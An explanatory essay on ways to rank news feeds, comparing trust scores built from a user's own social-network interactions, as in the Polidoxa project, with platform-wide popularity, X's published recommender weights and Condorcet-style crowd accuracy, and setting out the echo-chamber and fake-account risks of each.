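# Ranking news by a user's own social-network interactions, and the echo-chamber risk

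## Three ways to rank news, and the terms used to judge them

Social networks and news sites carry far more articles than anyone could read in a day, so each needs a rule for ordering them. The simplest rule puts the newest first. Most large platforms instead rank articles by whether people opened, liked, shared or replied to them. Those people may be everyone on the platform, the reader's friends, or only the reader.

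How a feed ranks news matters more than how it ranks holiday photographs, because what people read about a public event shapes what they think happened. Some designers favour news from the reader's own circle. Polidoxa, a project that ran from 2011 to 2013, used interactions on Twitter (now X) to work out whom a user trusts, and in 2018 Facebook shifted its feed towards posts from friends and family. Supporters think the people a user interacts with are a decent guide to what deserves that user's attention. Critics think this approach mostly shows people what they already believe. Much of this dispute is about facts, but the two sides often use the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

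### One event, ten articles

Take an invented case. A city council votes to close a main road to cars, and ten articles about the vote circulate on a social network. Marta uses the network and follows four people there. In the past month she liked, retweeted or mentioned Ben 30 times, Carla 6 times, Dev 3 times and Ema once. Five of the articles drew a few dozen reactions each and none of her contacts shared them. The other five look like this:

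| Article | Contacts who shared it | Marta's interactions with those contacts | Reactions across the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling blog celebrating the vote | Ben | 30 | 800 |
| Analysis of the traffic data | Carla, Dev, Ema | 10 | 300 |
| Columnist's attack on the plan | none | 0 | 90,000 |
| City newspaper's report of the vote | none | 0 | 40,000 |
| Video interview with shopkeepers | none | 0 | 5,000 |

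Network-based ranking orders news by which of the user's contacts posted or endorsed it. If the system also weights contacts by how much Marta interacts with them, the cycling blog comes first with 30 and the traffic analysis second with 10. The other eight articles score zero, so a system with no other rule would have to drop them or sort them by time. Marta's 30 likes, retweets and mentions of Ben are an interaction signal, a count of such actions that the system uses to measure how much she trusts him.

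Popularity ranking adds up reactions from the whole platform and gives every user the same order. The columnist's attack ranks first by a wide margin, the newspaper's report second and the video third. Marta's four contacts count only as four accounts among many thousands.

Recommender ranking uses a statistical model to predict which posts each user will react to, and orders them by that prediction, whether they come from people the user follows or from strangers. Suppose Marta often watches local videos to the end and comments on them, whoever posted them. A model with access to that history will probably put the shopkeepers' interview first, even though nobody she knows has shared it.

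So each method gives Marta a different top story, and none ranks the newspaper's report first, though it may be the only one with the date of the closure and a list of the streets. Different made-up numbers could have put it first, but only by luck, because none of the three methods checks whether an article is true.

All three use engagement, the industry's word for clicks, likes, shares, replies and other recorded reactions. Popularity ranking counts everyone's past engagement with an article, an interaction signal counts one user's past engagement with a person, and a recommender estimates one user's future engagement with a post. A finding about one may not hold for the other two.

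### Counting friends and weighing friends

A system can use someone's network in two ways. It can weight each contact by how often the user interacts with them, as in Marta's case, or it can count how many contacts endorsed an item. Marta chats with Ben a lot, so weighting puts the cycling blog he endorsed first, above the traffic analysis that Carla, Dev and Ema endorsed. Counting reverses these two, because the traffic analysis has three endorsers and the blog has one.

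Counting treats three endorsements as three separate opinions, even though Carla, Dev and Ema may all have found the analysis in the same newsletter. Weighting depends on Marta's habits, which depend partly on the feed. If the system shows her Ben's posts first, she has more chances to like them, and his count rises further. Counting needs only a list of whom she follows, so it works from her first day on the network, while weighting needs a history of her interactions. An experiment in which people believe an article more readily when several friends have shared it supports counting, but it doesn't show that the friend whose posts someone likes most often is the friend whose judgement they would trust about a road closure.

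### Homophily, bubbles and echo chambers

People tend to connect with others who resemble them in age, schooling, income and politics, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Marta met Ben and Ema at a cycling club, and her other two contacts are friends of theirs, so even a purely chronological feed of the four would lean towards cyclists. Any system that ranks by contacts inherits this kind of bias from the user's network.

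The effect of such ranking has several names, which people often use interchangeably. According to *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025), systematic reviews found definitions so varied that results were sometimes impossible to compare, and one critic has dismissed the whole vocabulary as "the dumbest metaphor on the internet". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers the clearest solution in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018, printed in the 2020 volume of *Episteme*), which separates two conditions by their cause.

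A person is in an epistemic bubble when their sources leave out other relevant views, perhaps by accident. Marta is in one if none of her four contacts ever passes on an article by a shopkeeper or driver who objects to the closure, even though nobody has hidden the objections from her or told her to ignore them. A narrow feed isn't enough, since *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* quotes Nguyen as requiring "inadequate coverage", which is a matter of judgement. If Marta's contacts never mention cricket and she has no reason to care about it, she is not in a bubble about cricket.

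An echo chamber is a group whose members hear their own views repeated and have learned to distrust outsiders. For example, the organisers of an online drivers' group might tell each newcomer that the city newspaper takes money from property developers. A member can read the newspaper every morning and still be in the echo chamber, because they take any article that contradicts the group as further proof of the bribe.

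Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers call for different remedies. Pollock, in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, sets out Nguyen's view that an epistemic bubble is fairly easy to break, while an echo chamber is especially hard to leave. Marta needs only to see the shopkeepers' interview, but the driver has already seen the newspaper, and seeing more of it may make matters worse. This limits what can be blamed on ranking alone. A ranking rule can leave out articles by itself, but people usually have to be taught to distrust outsiders. A feed can give whoever teaches them a larger audience.

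A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by an algorithm's personalisation rather than by the person's own choice of contacts. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term and made it the title of a 2011 book. His best-known example was his own Facebook page. He had conservative friends there and wanted to hear from them, but he clicked more often on links from his progressive friends, and one day he noticed that Facebook's software had dropped the conservatives from his feed.

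Pariser's clicks on his friends' links played the same role as Marta's likes do for Ben. An interaction signal can therefore narrow a feed through both homophily, because a user's contacts are already like the user, and weighting, because the system favours the most congenial of those contacts. Counting endorsements involves only homophily.

### Four tests of a sound signal

Whether interactions are a "sound" signal of what deserves attention depends on what the signal is meant to identify. There are at least four possible targets, and a signal can identify one well and another badly.

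The signal may pick items that are relevant, accurate or varied. Relevant items bear on the reader's life or interests. Ben's posts are probably relevant to Marta, because he lives in the same city and rides the same road. His record on accuracy is unknown, and the number of times Marta liked his photographs is weak evidence about it. Items are varied if a reader of the top few meets more than one side of the question. Marta's contacts do poorly on variety. Popularity ranking might do better for her, or it might fill the screen with ten versions of the same angry column.

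Finally, the signal may be hard to fake. A company with ten thousand false accounts can push an article up a popularity ranking, but it would find it much harder to affect Marta's interaction counts, because only she can add to them. It could still fool Ben or take over his account. Resistance to manipulation is the best technical argument for a personal signal, and it holds even if Marta's friends are no wiser than anyone else's.

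People who disagree about ranking often judge it by different criteria. One person may praise a friend-based feed for its relevance while another condemns it for its lack of variety, and both may be right.

### How a large feed works in 2026

No big commercial feed now uses network-based ranking alone. X's feed is the easiest to inspect because the company publishes code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised on 10 January 2026 to release the code behind its main feed, For You, and that the engineers did so ten days later. Fuller releases followed.

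The description that accompanies the May version (X, 2026) is the best guide to the design. The system draws candidate posts from two sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a search of the whole platform. For the search, one part of the model turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then pools both sets and passes them to a single ranking model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots).

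For each candidate post the model estimates the probability that this user will take each of a series of actions. The May description lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Final score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

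Likes and reposts have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, which push a post down.

The weights were published later, on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the August code with the help of AI, gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, and finds that the system multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75.

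Suppose the model gives Marta a 10 per cent chance of liking the shopkeepers' video and an 8 per cent chance of replying to it. Ignoring all other actions, the video scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.45, which the discount for strangers lowers to about 0.34. For Ben's post about the cycling blog, the model gives a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The stranger's video ranks higher because a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

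Friendship still affects the score. According to JOPR's reading, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. If Ben follows Marta back and qualifies for this bonus, his post scores 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 and ranks above the video. But the bonus rewards only the chance that she will reply, so a close friend whose posts Marta reads carefully but never replies to gains nothing from it.

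Marta's 30 interactions with Ben enter the system as raw data. *Phoenix*, the technical note on X's ranking model, lists inputs that include the user's past posts of interest, who wrote them and what the user did with each. The model may well learn from these that Marta reacts to Ben, but it doesn't store a score for how much she trusts him. An earlier version of the feed had something closer to a trust score. *X Algorithm System Diagram* describes a component called RealGraph, which scored the strength of the relationship between one user and another. According to *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, the current code no longer includes it. X writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which seems slightly at odds with its hand-set bonus for mutual followers.

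Of the four tests, the published design is built mostly for relevance, in the narrow sense of what a user will react to. None of the fifteen predicted actions concerns accuracy, although separate filters remove spam and violent material. The design also promotes some variety, mainly of authors and content. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent, and a later step penalises posts that closely resemble others in the list. Neither rule checks whether the remaining posts come from more than one political side.

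The design makes faking harder in one respect, because its weights apply to predictions about a single viewer. A thousand hostile reports therefore do not subtract a fixed amount from a post, though they might affect it through moderation or later training. Users can still write posts to provoke replies. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a commentary from early December 2026, X user Peter Mick reports that X had begun checking for labels on posts that fish for replies, apparently to deny them the reply points. He could not confirm from the public code that the penalty was in force.

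Exact figures for this feed go out of date quickly. Mick reports that the weight of a like rose from 0.5 in August to 0.708 in December, while the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 to 55.72. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). That might help the quiet friend whose posts Marta reads to the end without replying.

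## The case for ranking by the people you interact with

X's ranking model learns whom a user reacts to, but it doesn't score how much the user trusts anyone. The Polidoxa project set out to calculate such a score, show it to the user and order the news by it. Mazzara, Marraffa and colleagues introduced Polidoxa in *Polidoxa* (2011) as a combined social network and search engine, which they described as work in progress. Mazzara, Biselli and colleagues gave the fullest account in *Social Networks and Collective Intelligence* (2013), along with a prototype that ran on Twitter.

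### The complaint against editors and search engines

The argument starts from television news, where reporters, editors, directors and owners can each shorten or drop a story before it reaches the viewer. Media scholars call this gatekeeping. Mazzara and colleagues accept that it keeps out a good deal of rubbish, but they object that viewers can't answer back, pick the sources or ask for more about a subject, so a few organisations decide which issues the public thinks about at all. They also worry about ownership. Reuters used to cap any shareholding at 15 per cent to protect its independence, but after its merger with Thomson a single shareholder held 53 per cent.

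Search engines, in their view, replace the old gatekeeper with a new one. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, ranks a page by the number and standing of the pages that link to it. A good new page may wait months for those links, marketing agencies make a living by manipulating the results, and the searcher can neither see the ranking rule nor change it. If the figure they cite is right, about 80 per cent of people click only on the first three results, so the order matters a great deal.

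Mazzara and colleagues' claim that Facebook shows posts purely in chronological order was out of date by 2013, since Pariser's book had already described Facebook's software dropping his conservative friends from his feed. Their main point still holds, because neither company let users set how much weight to give each contact's judgement.

Polidoxa's motto offers an alternative, which is that people should believe first what they can check themselves, then what their closest contacts have checked. They should doubt what strangers, including official sources, say about things they have never seen until a trusted contact has verified it directly. There is common sense in this. If Ben gives Marta the wrong date for the road closure, she can ask him where he got it, and he will have to face her at the cycling club, whereas a newspaper editor doesn't owe her an explanation.

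The problem is the word "verified". Perhaps nobody in Marta's circle attended the council meeting, and a retweet doesn't show whether the person checked anything. If people followed the motto strictly, they would believe almost no foreign news, but a looser reading would let a rumour pass as checked because a friend repeated it.

### Trust as a number from 0 to 99

Polidoxa applies the motto by scoring trust between users. Trust(A, B) is a whole number from 0 to 99 that measures how much user A trusts user B. The score applies in one direction only, so Alice may give Bob 99 while Bob gives Alice 0.

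Trust also depends on the topic. Bob may give Alice a trust score of 0 on football and 99 on fashion. For each user and topic, the system can list the contacts the user considers experts and collect their opinions. This improves on a single score per friend, since Marta may well trust Carla on traffic data and nobody in her circle on monetary policy.

Trust falls with distance as well. A direct contact is one step away, a contact's contact is two steps away, and so on. In the simplest version, someone x steps away gets 99 divided by x. Mazzara and colleagues call this decline linear, though it is steep at first and then flattens out, and they think it too generous, because in their experience a contact three or four steps away is worth close to nothing. They also considered an inverse-square rule, borrowed from physics, which divides by x² instead. Starting both rules at 99 gives these values:

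| Steps away | 99 ÷ x | 99 ÷ x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 33 | 11 |
| 4 | 24.8 | 6.2 |

They left the choice between the rules open. Neither rule specifies how to combine endorsements from many distant people. If everybody has 100 contacts with little overlap, a user has about 10,000 people two steps away. If the system added up endorsements, those 10,000 would outweigh the 100 direct contacts even under the steeper rule. To keep close contacts on top, it would have to rank each story by its most trusted endorser, or cap how much distant people can contribute in total.

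To avoid shutting strangers out altogether, Polidoxa's designers planned a second list of people from outside the user's circle who looked promising. The system would hold them in "quarantine", and the user could make any of them a direct contact.

### The Twitter prototype

The working software was much simpler. In his master's thesis at the Technical University of Denmark, *Prototype implementation of a social network application for the Polidoxa Project*, Chamot set out to build a search engine that prioritizes links from people close to the user. The prototype covers only direct contacts and has no separate scores by topic.

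A user logs in with a Twitter account and gives each contact a static trust value, which starts at 50 per cent and which the user can change at any time. A search for a keyword returns the contacts' tweets that contain it, with the most trusted contact's first. The user can then switch to dynamic trust, which adds credit for interactions. Mazzara and colleagues put static trust on a scale from 0 to 10 and list five counts, each with its own coefficient. Taken as a plain sum, they give:

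Dynamic trust = static trust + a × favourites + b × retweets + c × mentions + d × Friday Follows + e × matching tweets

Favourites, later renamed likes, are the contact's tweets that the user marked as favourites. Retweets are the contact's tweets that the user reposted, and mentions are the user's tweets that name the contact. Friday Follow was a custom of recommending accounts to one's followers on Fridays. These four counts make up the interaction signal. The last term counts the contact's tweets that match the search, so it changes with each query.

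Only the administrator can set the coefficients a to e. Interactions more than a year old are not counted, so if the user stops answering a contact, that contact's value gradually moves back towards the static value.

In an invented example, a user trusts a newspaper slightly more than a blogger. The administrator has set 0.2 for each retweet and 0.1 for each favourite or mention. The other two coefficients are zero for simplicity.

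| | Newspaper | Blogger |
|---|---|---|
| Static trust | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Retweets × 0.2 | 1 → 0.2 | 4 → 0.8 |
| Favourites × 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 0.3 |
| Mentions × 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0.2 |
| Dynamic trust | 5.7 | 6.3 |

Nine small actions in a year put the blogger ahead. If the administrator cut both coefficients to a quarter of their values, the newspaper would rank higher again, by 5.55 to about 5.33. The result depends on a setting that the user cannot change, so the complaint that Google's users cannot configure its ranking applies to this setting too. A plain sum also has no upper limit. At 0.1 each, 101 favourites would lift a contact whom the user rated 0 above one whom the user rated 10 and never interacted with.

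Mazzara and colleagues illustrate the prototype with a search for "apple". Under static trust, the first results came from Ouest-France, a French regional newspaper, because the user had given it the highest value, 55 per cent. Under dynamic trust, the technology site TechCrunch moved to the top with 56.02 per cent because the user had interacted with it more. The designers argue that the user may believe Ouest-France is more trustworthy, but the user's activity indicates otherwise, and that recorded actions will correct biased judgements over time.

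The example doesn't support that claim. The database held test content, which its makers call realistic but which did not come from prolonged use. They left the analysis that might support the correction to future work. The search shows that the arithmetic works as designed, but not that TechCrunch deserved first place. It probably did for news about Apple the company, but a user could get the same result by trusting TechCrunch on technology and Ouest-France on everything else, which is what Polidoxa's unbuilt topic scores were for. The argument from behaviour also depends on interactions revealing trust rather than, say, amusement, which the prototype assumes.

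### Evidence that networks pick relevant news

Mazzara and colleagues hoped that readers would draw on "multi-biased" sources, meaning several with different slants. But Mazzara (2013), in *Polidoxa*, the abstract of an October lecture, expected the ranking to help users find posts by "like-minded people". The evidence that this kind of ranking helps users find relevant posts comes from other teams.

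The most careful early test predates Polidoxa. For *Short and Tweet* (2010), Chen, Nairn and colleagues built a website that recommended links to Twitter users and tested twelve versions of it, which differed in three ways. The links came either from the people the user followed and the people those people followed, or from a list of links popular across Twitter. The site matched links by topic to the user's own tweets, to the tweets of the accounts the user followed, or not at all. Some versions also gave a link points when people two steps away in the user's network had posted it.

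For three weeks 44 volunteers rated links as interesting or not. Each saw the top five from every combination, shuffled together, which produced 2,640 ratings. Leaving aside matches with the tweets of followed accounts, the share of links that users found interesting was:

| How the site ordered the links | Links from the user's network | Links popular across Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.0% | 32.5% |
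| By match with the user's own tweets | 61.1% | 51.2% |
| By network votes | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| By both | 72.1% | 69.3% |

On their own, the votes multiplied the odds that a link would interest the user by about four, and topic matching multiplied them by 2.6. Together they multiplied the odds by about 4.9, less than the 10.5 expected if the two effects were independent, presumably because a user's network already leans towards that user's subjects.

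Where the links came from made little difference. Random links from the user's network were no more interesting than random popular ones, and network votes worked about as well on popular links as on links from the network. This suggests a design that Polidoxa never tried, which would draw news from the whole platform and rank it by votes from the user's network.

The 32.5 per cent baseline, however, was a random selection from Tweetmeme's list of popular links. Chen and colleagues did not show users the most popular links in order, as Tweetmeme and the news-voting site Digg did. The experiment therefore shows that network votes beat a random selection of popular links, but not whether they would beat a good popularity ranking.

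The experiment also did not test interaction signals such as likes, retweets and mentions between the user and a contact. Its voting rule gave more power to people whom several of the user's contacts followed, and to people who tweeted rarely, on the theory that they post only when they have something worth sharing. Dynamic trust may well favor frequent posters instead, since they give the user more to like. The experiment is therefore closer to counting friends than to weighting them by interaction.

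Chen and colleagues did suggest that weighing might suit Facebook, where people connect more out of friendship than for information. *SocialNews* (Gartrell, Han and colleagues, 2011) proposed a system along those lines. It scored each Facebook friend on signs of closeness, with 12 points for a spouse, up to 6 each for shared photo tags and for visits to the same place, 5 for living in the same city and only up to 2 for posts on the user's wall. Then it searched for news about the things those friends liked. The low score for wall posts reflects Gartrell and colleagues' view that meeting in person was better evidence of a strong tie than messages on a screen. Their trial shows only that such a system could run, because it consisted of one of them ranking 20 of his own friends by hand and finding the results interesting, including stories that came from his Romanian wife's likes.

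They also cite a later study by Chen's team, which recommended Twitter conversations partly by the strength of the tie between people. The recommendations worked significantly better for people who used Twitter to socialise than for those who used it for information. If the same is true of articles, weighting them by interaction would work less well for readers who come for news.

Friendship influences what people choose to read. *Better the Tweeter you know* describes an experiment in which many users preferred tweets with more retweets, while the author's number of followers had no significant effect. When users saw both the retweet count and whether the author was a friend, each mattered less than it had alone, but more users relied on friendship than on the retweet count. This is evidence about preference, and people may prefer a friend's tweet because they like hearing from friends,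 regardless of the content.

### A feed that people kept using

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe one they launched in March 2025 for people who follow research. It collects posts about academic papers from the accounts a user follows and shows them newest first, without using interaction signals or predictions. A post qualifies if it links to a site that publishes papers or contains at least three keywords typical of announcements.

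Over the first six months, an average of 1,029 people used the feed each day, and none of them were paid or recruited through advertising. About half stopped using it after the first week. Those who stayed used it nearly as much sixteen weeks after their first visit as they did in their second week.

Greenwood and Garg also compared what 796 users liked in the week before and the week after they first opened the feed. The share of their likes that went to posts about papers rose by 3.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). Comparing shares rather than totals helps separate this change from a general increase in activity on Bluesky. But people may have tried the feed because they were already getting more interested in papers, and only a randomised trial could rule that out.

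This is decent evidence that a plain list of followed accounts can serve a professional interest. It is weaker evidence for the value of the network itself, because the filter for papers may account for most of the benefit. One user praised the feed because the main one had "descended into full politics", and a topic filter would fix that regardless of who wrote the posts. A fair test would compare Skygest with a feed of papers drawn from the whole platform. The design also finds too few posts for people who follow few researchers, so when fewer than ten are available, Greenwood and Garg add posts recommended to other users.

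They found that users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first in their feed as one that got no higher than fifth, although the feed was ordered only by time. This suggests that a feed's order can strongly affect interaction counts. Users may also open the feed just after a friend posts, so position may not explain the whole difference. Still, a system like Polidoxa's would treat the likes a friend gained by posting at the right time as a sign of the user's trust.

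### Resistance to fake accounts

In a Sybil attack, someone uses fake accounts to push something up a ranking. Mazzara and colleagues say that no marketing agency could influence a ranking based on the user's own network, and older mathematical work partly supports this claim.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation score can withstand fake accounts. Traupman explains that scores are symmetric if they stay the same when all the accounts swap names, so only the pattern of links counts. Cheng and Friedman wrote for a workshop on peer-to-peer file-sharing networks, but their result covers any symmetric score computed from the links between accounts.

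A platform-wide score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of follows and likes. Any symmetric score can be manipulated with fake accounts unless it gives everybody the same score, which is useless for ranking. Suppose Felix ranks near the bottom and Ben near the top. Felix registers one fake account for every real one and has the fakes follow and like each other in exactly the pattern of the real users. One of the fakes then has the same position in the fake network as Ben has in the real one, so it must get the same score as Ben, and Felix now owns an account near the top.

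PageRank in its basic form is a symmetric score, and Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that simple Sybil attacks work against it. Polidoxa's criticism of search engines is therefore better supported than it was in 2013.

A platform can break the symmetry without personalising anything by starting from a set of accounts that it has checked itself and letting trust spread outwards from them. Everyone still sees the same scores, but a copied network gains nothing because no checked account links to it. The drawback is that users must rely on whoever chose the starting accounts, which brings back a gatekeeper.

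The other solution is to start from the individual user. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such scores resist fakes, and one rule that qualifies uses maximum flow. It treats each interaction count as the width of a pipe, and Marta's trust in someone as the largest amount of water that could flow from her to that person. Her pipe to Ben has width 30. Ben once liked two of Felix's posts, so the pipe from Ben to Felix has width 2. Felix can add pipes of any width between himself and 10,000 fakes, but any water that reaches them must first pass through the pipe from Ben. No fake can therefore score more than 2 with Marta, which is Felix's own score.

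But all 10,000 fakes can score 2 at once. Stannat and colleagues point out that maximum flow keeps any single fake from outranking its maker but doesn't limit the fakes' total score. The damage depends on how the system uses the scores. If it ranks an article by its most trusted endorser, Felix's article gets 2 and stays below anything Ben shares. If it adds up the endorsers' scores, Felix's article gets 20,000. A safer rule would measure how much could flow to all the endorsers together, which the same pipe would limit to 2.

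Starting from one user's viewpoint does not by itself prevent manipulation, either. Personalised PageRank follows links at random from a chosen user and scores accounts by how often it reaches them. Stannat and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker creates one fake account and links it and their own account heavily to each other. The random path then keeps moving between the two, which raises their scores.

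Polidoxa's prototype avoids most of this by ignoring everyone except direct contacts. But its score counts matching tweets, and a contact can raise that count without any help from her by tweeting "apple" forty times. The planned full platform was more exposed because trust in a person would depend partly on the number of likes on their posts and their ratio of likes to dislikes, and Felix's fake accounts could supply plenty of likes.

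The remaining way for an attacker to gain influence is to get the user to interact with the attacker's accounts. Stannat and colleagues use the term "attack edges" for the genuine interactions that connect an attacker's accounts to honest ones. These take little effort to create on a social network, whereas in a file-sharing network the attacker has to do real work for somebody first. An account that posts pretty photographs of bicycles may collect thirty likes from Marta within a month, and under dynamic trust it would then rank alongside Ben when it begins to post about the council. The ranking method can't prevent this, because by every measure available to the system she does trust the account.

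The attacker can also reach Marta through her friends, if the system counts contacts of contacts. Under the simplest Polidoxa rule, everyone Ben follows gets 49.5 from Marta, whether he has known them for years or followed them back out of politeness. An attacker would do best to seek follows from people like Ben, who have many followers and follow back easily, since each one gives access to thousands of feeds.

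## The case for ranking by what the whole platform likes

Ranking by Marta's contacts shields her feed from strangers with bad intentions, but it also ignores every stranger who knows something about the road closure, whereas popularity ranking counts them all. Its supporters argue that a large crowd can be right far more often than any of its members, an argument the French mathematician Condorcet stated precisely in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain his theorem and later repairs to it in *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

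### What the jury theorem needs

Suppose one article reports that the council voted to close the road for good, and another reports that it approved a six-month trial. Each reader likes the article they believe, and the platform puts the one with more likes on top. Condorcet showed that, under certain conditions, the majority is right more often than a single reader, and its accuracy rises toward certainty as the number of readers grows.

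Suppose readers choose between two articles, and each reader is slightly more likely than not to choose the correct one. A majority of ten readers may well be wrong, but a majority of ten thousand is likely to be right. This requires one of the articles to be correct, which is clear enough when they disagree about the length of a road closure, but much less clear when they disagree about whether closing the road was wise. Readers also have to make their mistakes independently, so that one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

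Condorcet also assumed that everybody votes on the same question, but people click "like" for different reasons. A reader may like the columnist's attack because it is funny. People who doubt an article mostly scroll past it, so a count of likes doesn't record their doubt. Even if every other condition held, the theorem would support ranking articles by how many people judged them true, which likes measure only loosely.

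### Eleven friends and ten thousand strangers

Say that Marta has eleven friends rather than four, and that each of them, judging alone, is right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority is right when at least six of them are. The chance of that is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of the chance that exactly k friends are right:

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k friends out of eleven. Asking all eleven instead of one raises her chance of a correct answer from 60 per cent to about 75.

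Among 10,000 strangers who are each right only 52 per cent of the time, an average of 5,200 will be right, with a standard deviation (the typical variation around that average) of about 50. The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls 200 below average, or four standard deviations, which happens roughly three times in 100,000. Although each stranger is less likely to be right than each friend, the majority of the strangers is far more likely to be right than the majority of the friends. About 300 strangers would be enough to match the eleven friends.

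If each stranger is right 48 per cent of the time instead, the majority is right only about three times in 100,000. The crowd's advantage therefore depends on whether its average member is right more than half the time, which a platform can't tell from the likes. For a well-reported council vote, the average reader probably is. For a false story that appeals to a common prejudice, the average reader may well be wrong more often than right, and then popularity ranking puts the false article first almost every time.

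Friends rarely judge alone, though. Marta's friends talk to each other and read some of the same things, so their errors tend to coincide. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when one friend's mistake gives no hint of another's and 1 when all of them are always right or wrong together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on committees of problem-solvers, gives the formula for votes:

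Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Marta's eleven friends, with a correlation of 0.12, are equivalent to 11 / 2.2, or five, independent friends. If each friend is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five independent friends is right about 68 per cent of the time, seven percentage points less than if all eleven were independent.

This is an approximation. It matches how widely the vote share varies and ignores every other feature of the way the errors overlap. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which applies the same shortcut to teams of language models, labels it as an approximation too. With that caveat, here is what the same correlation does to the strangers:

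| Group | Each member is right | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, errors correlated at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 friends | 60% | 75% | 68% |
| 10,000 strangers | 52% | over 99.99% | 55% |
| 10,000 strangers | 48% | under 0.01% | 45% |

A correlation that slightly reduces the friends' accuracy removes nearly all of the better-informed crowd's gain. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people join, so at a correlation of 0.12 the ten thousand strangers count as about eight. To stay ahead of the friends' 68 per cent, the strangers' errors would have to correlate at less than about 0.007. That might be realistic for people who have never met and who read different newspapers, but it is hard to believe for people who have all just read the same headline.

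### When everybody makes the same mistake

The damage a correlation does also depends on its source. Suppose all eleven friends rely on one newsletter. Each friend is right 72 per cent of the time on the two-thirds of stories where the newsletter is sound, but only 36 per cent of the time on the third where it is misleading. Their average accuracy is 60 per cent and the correlation is 0.12. By exact calculation, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time, in line with the shortcut. Adding more readers of the newsletter wouldn't help, because the majority of even a million would still be wrong on the third of stories where it misled them.

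A newsletter could instead mislead the friends on only one story in nine, but so badly that each is then right just 12 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent on the other stories. Their average accuracy is again 60 per cent and the correlation again 0.12, but the majority of eleven is right 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than if the friends had been independent. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, credit Kaniovski with the general point that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation together don't determine how often a majority is right.

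Because of cases like these, Dietrich and Spiekermann call Condorcet's infallible crowd untenable, though they think larger groups do tend to become more reliable. In the version of the theorem they find more plausible, a huge crowd is right when the circumstances its members share, such as the evidence everyone has seen, point towards the truth, and half the time when they point neither way. If the city newspaper got the length of the closure wrong and everyone else copied it, a vote among the eleven friends or the ten thousand strangers could not correct the error, but one person who had sat in the council chamber could. Following Polidoxa's motto would favour that witness if Marta knows them, while a popularity ranking would count them as one vote in ten thousand.

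They also see unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better. A group can do worse as it grows if the new members know much less than the existing ones. If Carla understands traffic data well, Marta may do better to ask her than to poll everyone.

### Likes that follow other likes

Unlike voters in a secret ballot, users of a popularity-ranked feed can usually see the running total of likes, which also sets the order of the articles. This can lead them to follow earlier users' choices, which economists call herding, or an information cascade. A crowd can reach the wrong judgment this way even if every member is sensible.

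Suppose visitors arrive one at a time, each with a private hunch that is right 60 per cent of the time, and each can see which of the two articles earlier visitors liked. Suppose also that a visitor whose hunch clashes with a single earlier like goes with the hunch. If the first two visitors liked the same article, the third does best to join them even against her own hunch, because two hunches outweigh one. The fourth visitor therefore learns nothing from her like and does the same, as does everyone after him. If the first two disagreed, their likes cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. The first two are both right 36 per cent of the time and both wrong 16 per cent of the time, so the crowd settles on the right article in 36 cases out of 52, or 69 per cent, however large it grows. If ten thousand such visitors couldn't see each other's likes, the majority would almost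 always like the right article.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts looked for this kind of effect in real people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 participants, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest at random among eight "worlds", each of which showed how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started at zero downloads in each world. The researchers could therefore compare how the same songs fared in eight separate runs, which is impossible when observing a real platform because each article there has only one history.

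In all eight worlds, the hits were bigger and the flops smaller than in the independent group, who chose without seeing the download counts. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The first version of the experiment showed the songs in a grid in random positions, with the counts beside them. The second showed them in a single column ranked by popularity, with the most downloaded at the top. In the second version, the gap between hits and flops was wider and the results varied more between worlds.

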